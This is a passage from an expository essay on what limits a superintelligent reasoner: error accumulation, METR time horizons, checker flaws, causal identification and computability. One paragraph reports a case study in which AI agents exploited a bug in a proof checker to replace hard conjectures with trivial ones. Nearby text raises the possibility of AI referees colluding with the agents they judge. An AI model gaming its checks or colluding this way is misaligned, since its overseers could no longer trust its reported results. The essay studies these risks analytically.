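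Over 100,000 steps, however, the same reasoner would succeed only about 0.005 per cent of the time. Catching a fixed share of mistakes delays the decline LeCun described but doesn't prevent it, so a reasoner has to catch a larger share as tasks get longer.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting can provide stricter checks with little computation. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

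Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model. The copy saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system kept asking for answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

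pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes results in about one error in a million steps, and a lead of four results in about one in a hundred million. A task a thousand times longer therefore needs a lead only about one and a half votes larger. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

Shared errors were the main danger here too. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps never erred at the same step. During the full task, however, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had the system discard answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

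The experiment refutes the claim that errors must accumulate in any long task a language model does. We can infer much less from it about research, because every step had one right answer and the model received a correct strategy at the start. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* from *insight*, and they tested only execution. Nobody knows how to divide the search for a new theory of physics into a million small steps where the right answer is also the one the model gives most often.

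### How long AI agents last before they fail

METR measures AI agents on more varied work, mostly in software. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best agent had a time horizon of 59 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that a simple model fitted METR's results. If task length is measured by how long a human would take, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The time horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For 99 per cent reliability, tasks would have to be about one-seventieth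 as long as for 50 per cent.

Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6 per cent for 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. People may have been better than agents at correcting mistakes. Another possibility, Ord pointed out, is that the longest tasks separated strong people from weak ones.

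In February 2026 he dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the rate to change during a task. The rate fell for every model, and it fell faster for people. This suggests that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has probably understood the task.

But the average failure rate can fall even if the chance of failure on each task stays the same from hour to hour. Suppose agents have a 10 per cent chance of failing each hour on half of all tasks, and a 50 per cent chance on the other half. In the first hour, 30 per cent of attempts fail. By the third hour, most of the remaining attempts are at the easier tasks, so only about 19 per cent fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves alone are not enough to tell this kind of mixture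 from agents that become more reliable as they go.

Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly. If the failure rate is constant within each task, completing a one-hour task twice should be as hard as completing a two-hour task once. In one release of METR's data, the five leading models repeated a success more often than a constant rate would imply, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao's method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, and nobody can test that with METR's data. So it remains unclear whether agents get better or worse at avoiding failure as they work.

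Taking a vote among an agent's own attempts will not help with a task the agent always fails. Zhao cites a finding that METR's runs of the same agent on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

Time horizons have grown very quickly. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the method's assumption that the times people take to complete tasks are exactly known. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error as large as the differences between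 individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

Horizons at high reliability are far less certain. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability, a constant failure rate implies a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99 per cent. The falling failure rate that Ord now finds more plausible implies less than a minute and a half. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

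The horizons also depend on tasks having answers that a program can check. METR found in follow-up work that agents' scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the share in March, but well below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models may have lacked judgement partly because developers find it hard to train them on work that no program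 can score.

### Can a reasoner check its own work?

Early experiments on self-correction gave poor results. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models to review their answers to school mathematics problems and correct any mistakes. GPT-4's score fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89 per cent after another, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5, its score rose from about 76 to 84 per cent.

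The model could often find a better answer once someone told it that the first was wrong, but it had no reliable way to tell on its own. Running code can produce an error message that reveals a mistake, which is one reason language models improved so quickly at programming.

Self-checking can also improve with training. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a model scored about 11 percentage points lower on its second attempt at hard mathematics problems than on its first. After they used reinforcement learning to train it to correct itself, it scored about 4 points higher on the second attempt. More recent models routinely backtrack while they reason, and an agent could hardly complete work that would take a person 27 hours without fixing some of its own mistakes.

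These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for reaching answers they already knew to be right, so it learned what its mistakes looked like from an outside check. A reasoner can apply what it learned this way to new problems without help. But if its training rewarded a certain kind of wrong answer, it will probably miss that kind of mistake when it reviews its work. Logic also limits what a reasoner can prove about its own reliability.

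### Errors the checker cannot see

Developers improve AI systems by scoring what they do, so a fault in the scoring can become a fault in the system. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of scoring very capable systems the *evaluation problem*. Developers need frequent, exact feedback on general ability that stays accurate for work no person can do. Models already master new tests soon after researchers write them. Above the human level, researchers can't compare a system's answers with human ones, and human judges may be too slow or unable to tell good answers from bad.

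A weaker judge can sometimes test a stronger system. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was far easier to check than to find, and Hernández-Orallo used a fairly weak model to test much stronger ones. Testing is harder when judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it, as with a philosophical argument or a plan for the next ten years of research.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study, led by Davide Paglieri, of what can happen when a check is flawed. The researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference, where a program checked the proofs. When the agents began to struggle, one discovered that a bug in the checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems.

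Some agents objected to the cheating without being told to. They pointed it out to the others, tried to alert the organisers, and finally started a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but the researchers thought the agents could have contained it if they had been able to punish cheats or call in a person. The objecting agents noticed that a proof was of the wrong thing, which the checker missed because it tested only whether the proof was valid. Adding more copies of the same checker would not have helped. Genewein and colleagues warn, however, that AI referees might collude with the agents they judge or be persuaded by them. Referees built from the same model might also share its blind spots.

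A small flaw in a checker matters more as the search for answers gets larger. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof and one in every 10,000 wrong proofs. If a mathematician submits ten proofs, of which five are correct, the checker will almost certainly sort them perfectly. Now suppose an AI system submits a million attempts at a hard problem and only one is correct. The checker will accept that one and about 100 wrong ones, so about 99 per cent of the accepted proofs will be wrong.

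A second checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes would accept only about one of those 100 wrong proofs. If it had the same bug as the first, it would accept all 100. A system that searches for proofs the checker will accept could get more wrong proofs through than these figures suggest, because it would find the bug sooner than random attempts would.

A superintelligence checking its own ideas could make far more guesses than people can and follow much longer chains of reasoning, but both would give errors more chances to go undetected. As the million-move puzzle shows, there need not be a fixed limit on the number of steps if the checks are accurate enough and fail in different ways. A million copies of one mind, trained on the same data, could correct each other's random errors and still share a false assumption. To find that error, they would need a check that does not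 depend on the assumption, which for claims about the physical world usually means an experiment.

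## What can be learned about a domain without acting in it?

Learning about a domain from *inside* means acting, experimenting or being tested in it, as chemists do when they mix two liquids and see what happens. Learning from *outside* means relying on general reasoning, other domains, texts or passive observation. Astronomers have to learn about stars this way, by watching and reasoning, because they can't experiment on them.

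People can learn a lot about a domain without acting in it. Astronomers know which elements stars contain because each element gives off light of particular colours. But they could match colours to elements only because chemists had heated the elements in laboratories. A language model that learns chemistry from scientific papers also depends on experiments that people did.

Thinking can draw out the consequences of what a reasoner already knows and produce new explanations. But if two explanations both fit everything the reasoner has observed, more thinking won't show which is true. A superintelligence that couldn't act in a domain would therefore have a limit on what it could learn there, which more speed or memory couldn't remove. People disagree about how much it could learn before reaching that limit.

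### General relativity from a falling apple

In 2008 Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars start to brighten and dim in a pattern that sends one bit a second for about a month and a half. People spend ten years analysing these four million bits, and two theories survive. One treats the message as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. A second message fits only the picture theory. After a few more messages, people have worked out much of the physics of another universe.

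Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that the data limit what anyone can infer. On average, each extra bit rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thinks people are nowhere near this limit.

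The arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose a reasoner initially gives general relativity one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of being true. If each bit of evidence halved the odds against it, a thousand bits would make it about as likely as not. A single full-colour webcam picture, 640 pixels by 480, takes up more than seven million bits.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that extra bits don't help if they are the wrong ones. With the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera shows hardly more than a toy one. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds that force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. On video, two apples fall in the same direction, which looks like evidence against the theory. To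 measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

The video also fits many other explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the scene might be a simulation. titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without using Newton's or Einstein's laws of gravity.

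Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he said only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. Mathematicians had worked out curved geometries before Einstein needed them, and the accelerating spaceship is close to the thought experiment that started Einstein on his theory. titotal answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that the frames would have to give some reason to choose them. The evidence that led astronomers to prefer Einstein's theory would not appear in a webcam video of an apple. Mercury's orbit shifted by an extra hundredth of a degree per century, and photographs of an eclipse showed the Sun bending starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

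Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. titotal agrees that, given the same experimental results, an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did. In Yudkowsky's story, the second message rules out a theory that had survived ten years of thought. People finally gain power over the aliens by reading their physics papers, sending instructions to their laboratories and talking someone into mixing some vials.

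Kevin Kelly, who denies that intelligence is a single thing, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to progress. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could find out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published and thinking about it. Somebody would have to do experiments, which take time because cells grow at their own pace.

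A good reply is that published work may contain answers that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil made blood less thick, while others reported unusually thick blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. A superintelligence that had read everything might find thousands of such connections. But it would need trials to find out which were real, so the example is compatible with Kelly's view.

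### Two worlds that look the same

Some questions stay open however long a reasoner watches. Suppose two lamps, X and Y, stand in a locked shop window. Each is on half the time, at random, and they always match. Someone who can only watch them cannot tell whether X controls Y or a hidden switch controls both.

| | X controls Y | A hidden switch controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Watching: both are 0 | Half the time | Half the time |
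| Watching: both are 1 | Half the time | Half the time |
| Watching: X and Y differ | Never | Never |
| Someone sets X to 1: Y is 1 | Always | Half the time |

Someone who only watches will see the same thing in both worlds. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and here every observation is equally likely under both. If a reasoner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of X controlling Y, perhaps because that is simpler, the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a trillion observations, even if the reasoner has unlimited computing power, as AIXI does.

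A child who can turn X on by hand at random moments, overriding whatever normally controls it, will learn more about whether X controls Y than a superintelligence that can only watch. If Y is ever off when the child turns X on, X does not control Y. Each time Y is on, the odds that X controls it double, so even odds would become 1,024 to 1 after ten such trials.

Cardiologists ran into a problem like this in the 1980s. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In a trial reported in 1989, patients on two of these drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of patients on a placebo. The irregular beats were a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them did not repair, and the drugs were themselves dangerous.

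Passive data often reveal more than a correlation. Suppose a loose wire sometimes puts out lamp X, and lamp Y goes out at the same moment. If the watcher knows that the fault directly affects only X, they can infer that X affects Y. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and it is nearly as good as a deliberate one. Doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke, partly by ruling out other explanations one at a time. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this kind of inference, but the data would still have to contain some difference that distinguishes one explanation from another.

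### Data that nobody has

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make a more general argument about what econometricians call *identification problems*, which more data of the same kind cannot solve. The lamps are an example, but Dominitz and Manski write mostly about missing data.

In polling from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump for US president, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people in the sample had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. Pollsters usually reach a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. The weaker assumption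 that support in the two groups differed by at most five percentage points puts Trump's support between about 49.5 and 59.3 per cent.

Medical researchers always have missing data, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. The lamp data have the same gap. Y was on whenever X was on without anyone having turned it on. But X is off half the time, and the data don't show whether Y would have been on at those times if someone had turned X on. So the chance that Y is on after someone turns X on could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent, and the two possible worlds are the two ends of that range.

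A randomised trial fills the gap by assigning drugs by chance, so that each group shows roughly how the other would have done on the same drug. In real trials, some patients drop out or don't take their pills, which leaves new gaps.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI systems will do better than people at choosing assumptions to fill such gaps. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill the gaps with artificial values, assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Many researchers think this assumption is safe if they record enough facts about each case, but Dominitz and Manski see no general reason to think so. They admit that a future AI might find an approach that people can't yet imagine.

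Their forecast is less well supported than their mathematics. Even if most published methods make a bad assumption, an AI system doesn't have to make it. A language model that has read Manski's work could report a range instead of a single figure. The mathematical limit applies to any reasoner, so it restricts people just as much. A machine could still gain an advantage by obtaining a different kind of data, such as a follow-up survey of people who did not respond.

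### Models that have read only old books

Training on text is the main way current AI systems learn about a domain without acting in it. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that this limits which ideas the systems can have, and call this the *abstraction barrier*. People who write about the world have already divided it into concepts such as force and cause. Alexander Lerchner, the member of the group who proposed the hypothesis, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because discovering them requires an agent that experiences the physical world and connects it with symbols. If he is right, an AI trained on human writing may surpass people only in speed and memory, though a large group of such AIs might still amount to a superintelligence.

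Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model given only what was known in 1600 probably couldn't reach general relativity, but nobody alive then could have reached it by thinking alone either. This thought experiment removes three centuries of both measurements and concepts, so it can't show which the model would need more.

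A fairer test would use texts that end just before a discovery, when much of the evidence was already in print. In February 2026 Hassabis proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) describes a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. He trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of the model's outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop the idea. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

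The largest model of this kind in April 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They tested whether it could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, from a few examples, though it had been taught nothing about computers. It sometimes could, but its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

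Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Old books have new prefaces, and libraries get dates wrong. Levine and colleagues found that talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. A model that appeared to predict a later discovery might therefore have read about it.

The models are also weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that, on a test of school science, a model with a 1913 cutoff did about as well as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny model trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it could not keep an explanation going for more than a few sentences. So for now these experiments can't show what a modern model would do with old evidence. Levine and colleagues estimate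 that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Another approach is to give a modern model old problems with the names changed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival proposals reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether. With the real names, the model was right 87 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics, this fell to 48 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. Relativity was the only case the model still always got right, and its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. This suggests that the model was remembering history and could not judge the proposals on their merits,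 but the test had only five cases, two of them invented.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, gives a reason to expect such failures. He accepts that language models can generalise from many examples and prove theorems from given assumptions, but he thinks they lack *abduction*, the ability to guess a new explanation. Einstein had very little data that Newton's theory could not explain, so generalising from data would not have led him to general relativity. Zahavy suggests grounding models in physically realistic simulations.

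In an experiment also described by Science and Technology Daily, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Even so, Mullainathan called an AI's May 2026 refutation of a conjecture of Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of such leaps therefore looks too strong, at least for mathematics.

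Models trained on text can also make correct guesses about nature that go beyond what they have read. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They counted how often the models exactly reproduced results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models reproduced more of these results when a larger share of their training data consisted of facts that appeared only once.

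The explanation uses a statistical method that Good published in 1953. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species that appear there only once, the next butterfly has roughly a one in five chance of being a new species. Similarly, when many facts appear only once in the training data, many more are probably missing from it. A well-calibrated model trained on such data will make more guesses about things it has not read, and some of them will be true.

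But many of these guesses will be false. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if plausible guesses have a probability p of being true, the model will make an average of p/(1 − p) discoveries for each false guess. This means one discovery per false guess if p is a half, and one per nine false guesses if p is a tenth. Someone then has to find out which guesses are true, and how hard this is varies enormously between domains.

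### Learning Go without human games

In Go, a program can test moves with almost no effort. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of the game and placed stones at random. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, searching through possible continuations before each move. It then adjusted its neural network to match the search's move choices more closely and predict the winner more accurately, which improved later searches.

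After three days of training against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That earlier version had begun by studying human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer some that professionals had not known.

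AlphaGo Zero is evidence against a strong version of the abstraction barrier, since it found good ideas that it could not have taken from human writing. Lerchner could reply that Go is made of symbols to begin with. The rules already define each point on the board as empty, black or white, whereas someone has to decide how to divide a cell or an economy into parts.

Go also has exact rules, so a game played inside a computer is a real game of Go. This let AlphaGo Zero play about 19 games a second. At five hours each, as a serious game between people might take, its roughly 4.9 million training games would have taken about 2,800 years to play one after another.

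### What a test costs

| Domain | Typical wait for a result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code | Seconds to hours | Whether the proof is valid, or whether the code passes its tests |
| Simulations | Seconds to weeks | What happens under the rules the programmers chose |
| Laboratory biology | Hours to years | What happens in those cells or animals, with some noise |
| Societies | Years to decades | What happened once, with many other things changing |

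In mathematics and programming, a machine can test its guesses almost as fast as it makes them, without waiting for physical experiments. A faulty checker can still give wrong results. AI has had many of its most striking successes in these fields.

Biology is much slower. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, but a laboratory mouse lives for about two years, so testing whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long. Social policies can take even longer to test. A government that changes its pension system may wait decades for the full effects, and it can't rerun those decades without the change. Dominitz and Manski point out that climate scientists similarly have only one climate history from which to collect data.

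Reading is a poor substitute for tests in such fields. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the language model talkie called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 in which steamships take ten days to sail from London to New York. A more capable model might make better predictions, but plenty of intelligent people in 1930 made similar mistakes.

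Slow experiments reduce the advantage of fast thinking. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster but needs the same experiments will take four years. That makes it two and a half times as fast as people, but the definition by Genewein and colleagues requires a superintelligence to be at least ten times as fast. To qualify on this project, the machine would have to cut the waiting from four years to one.

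### Fewer and better experiments

Choosing experiments more cleverly can cut the waiting. Suppose exactly one of a bacterium's 1,024 genes makes it resistant to a drug, and switching off this gene removes the resistance. Testing the genes one at a time takes more than 500 experiments on average. A better method is to switch off half the genes, see whether the resistance disappears, and keep halving the group that must contain the gene. This takes ten experiments, one after another.

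The biologist can do still better by running ten experiments at once, which takes only as long as running one. Each gene gets a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment switches off every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. The resistance disappears only in the experiments that switch off the responsible gene, so the results give each digit of that gene's number.

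Any plan that works for every gene needs at least ten yes-or-no results, because nine results have only 512 possible patterns. This is the same limit that Yudkowsky described for the apple. Real savings would also be smaller, since a bacterium with half its genes switched off would probably die. Still, intelligence can replace a large share of the experiments, though not all of them.

Simulations can replace some experiments. Engineers can learn from simulated car crashes because they know the relevant physics well enough to trust the results. A simulation of the two lamps wouldn't show whether X controls Y, because the programmer would have to decide that before writing it. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody can precisely simulate novel organisms or complex weather over long periods.

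Simulations can also test whether AI systems can do experiments. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, put an AI scientist called Albert into five virtual worlds with hidden laws, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Albert has up to 24 hours in each world to use simulated instruments and form a theory. In early runs, ARIA found that agents sometimes looked through the records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. This is an efficient way to get the answer, but it would not work in a world that nobody had explored. ARIA stresses that the virtual worlds are not real laboratories.

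In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory guided by AI had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous operation. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the system had misinterpreted its X-ray measurements. The robots sped up the experiments, but people still had to check what the results meant.

In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work that they had not yet published. Penadés later said the pieces of the answer were already in print. The AI put them together, but people knew its explanation was right only because his team had done the experiments.

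Slow effects are the hardest to learn about. To find out whether a drug taken at 40 prevents dementia at 80, researchers may have to wait 40 years. A superintelligence could look for an early sign in the blood that predicts the disease, and test within months whether the drug changes it. But it would also have to know that changing the sign prevents the disease. Cardiologists in the 1980s wrongly assumed that changing a warning sign would prevent the harm it predicted.

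## What do logic and computability put beyond any reasoner?

There are kinds of questions that no reasoner could always answer correctly, even with unlimited data, time and memory, because a method that did so would lead to a contradiction. Most of the proofs use a technique called *diagonalisation*, which involves assuming that a method always gives the right answer, then constructing a case that does the opposite of whatever the method predicts.

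### Programs that never stop and truths without proofs

In 1936 Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, H's answer about D will be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

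The proof rules out a single program that is right about all programs. It doesn't identify a program whose behaviour nobody could ever work out, and many cases are easy, such as a loop that prints zeros. Ord and Tien Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the contradiction arises only when a type of machine can carry out the contrary procedure for its own type. A machine more powerful than any computer could solve the halting problem for ordinary computers, but not for machines like itself. Most researchers think a Turing machine could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If so, nobody can build a more powerful machine, and Turing's limit applies to every possible superintelligence.

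Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a program can check any proof. Gödel proved, in his first incompleteness theorem, that if a formal system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. The halting problem helps explain why. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove, for any given program, whether it stops. A computer could then solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs for the one it needed. No computer can solve the halting problem, so for at least one program that never stops, the system has no proof that it never stops.

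A statement with no proof in one system may have a proof in another. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used infinite sets to prove that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, though they can grow enormously first. The usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this result, known as Goodstein's theorem. Stronger axioms settle some of the statements that weaker ones leave open, but not all of them, and somebody has to judge whether the new axioms are true.

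### The sequence that defeats its predictor

Rudolf Carnap had been trying to find formal rules for drawing conclusions from experience. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used diagonalisation to prove that no such rules can meet two conditions at once. As *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates them in modern terms, the rules should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and a program should be able to carry them out.

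A simple program could forecast the next digit of a binary sequence by choosing whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It will be wrong every time if each digit is the opposite of its forecast.

| Digits so far | Forecast | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The program gets every digit of 101010… wrong, even though the pattern is simple. A better program could predict this sequence, but the same recipe would produce another that the better program gets wrong. Each of these sequences is computable, because anyone who has the predictor can run it and write down the opposite of each prediction. If a predictor gives probabilities instead, the recipe uses whichever digit the predictor rates as less likely, so the predictor never gives the right digit more than a 50 per cent chance.

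AIXI's method of prediction, *Solomonoff induction*, learns every computable pattern, but no program can carry it out. A program can approximate each forecast with a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but, as Sterkenburg explains, nobody can be sure that the latest estimate is better than the one before. A forecaster has to stop at some point and use the estimate it has. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a program, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. A more powerful kind of machine doesn't help, because the same argument applies to predictors of that kind.

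### Why powerful predictors cannot be simple

A program might still be able to learn all fairly simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. This follows from Putnam's recipe, because a program for the contrary sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each forecast. A predictor with a complexity of 100,000 bits must therefore fail on some sequence whose complexity is hardly more than 100,000 bits.

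Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros. Legg's theorem limits only how simple a predictor can be if it must learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity.

He also proved that above some value of n, a given formal system contains no proof that any particular predictor can learn all sequences up to n bits, although such predictors exist. Suppose the system contained such a proof for n equal to a million. A short program could search through all proofs until it found this one, then print the predictor. Writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so the program would be a short description of the predictor. This is a contradiction, because the predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits. Legg estimated that this limit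 on proof takes effect at around 1,000 bits, and concluded that the development of very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

Legg's theorems matter less in practice than they might seem to, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely hard to compute. Legg showed that one fairly simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Any sequence it can't learn must keep exceeding that bound, which is already about 10⁹⁰ steps for the 300th digit. It would be strange to find such a sequence in nature. But Legg's predictor is also far too slow to be practical, since it runs every program of up to n bits before making its prediction.

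### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Putnam's recipe uses a copy of the predictor, but a device that can read the forecast works just as well. Suppose a machine has to display at 11.59 whether a lamp will be on at noon. A sensor reads the display and switches the lamp on if the forecast is "off", and off if it is "on". The displayed forecast will be wrong however intelligent the machine is. The machine could work out in advance that its display will be wrong, and could even print the correct answer and seal it in an envelope, but it can't display that answer.

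Some forecasts change what they describe and still come true. Suppose 10,000 cars would cross a bridge if nobody published a forecast, but one driver stays away for every four cars forecast. A forecast of 10,000 would be wrong, because only 7,500 cars would come. A forecast of 8,000 would keep 2,000 drivers away and be right. No forecast works for the lamp, which can only be on or off.

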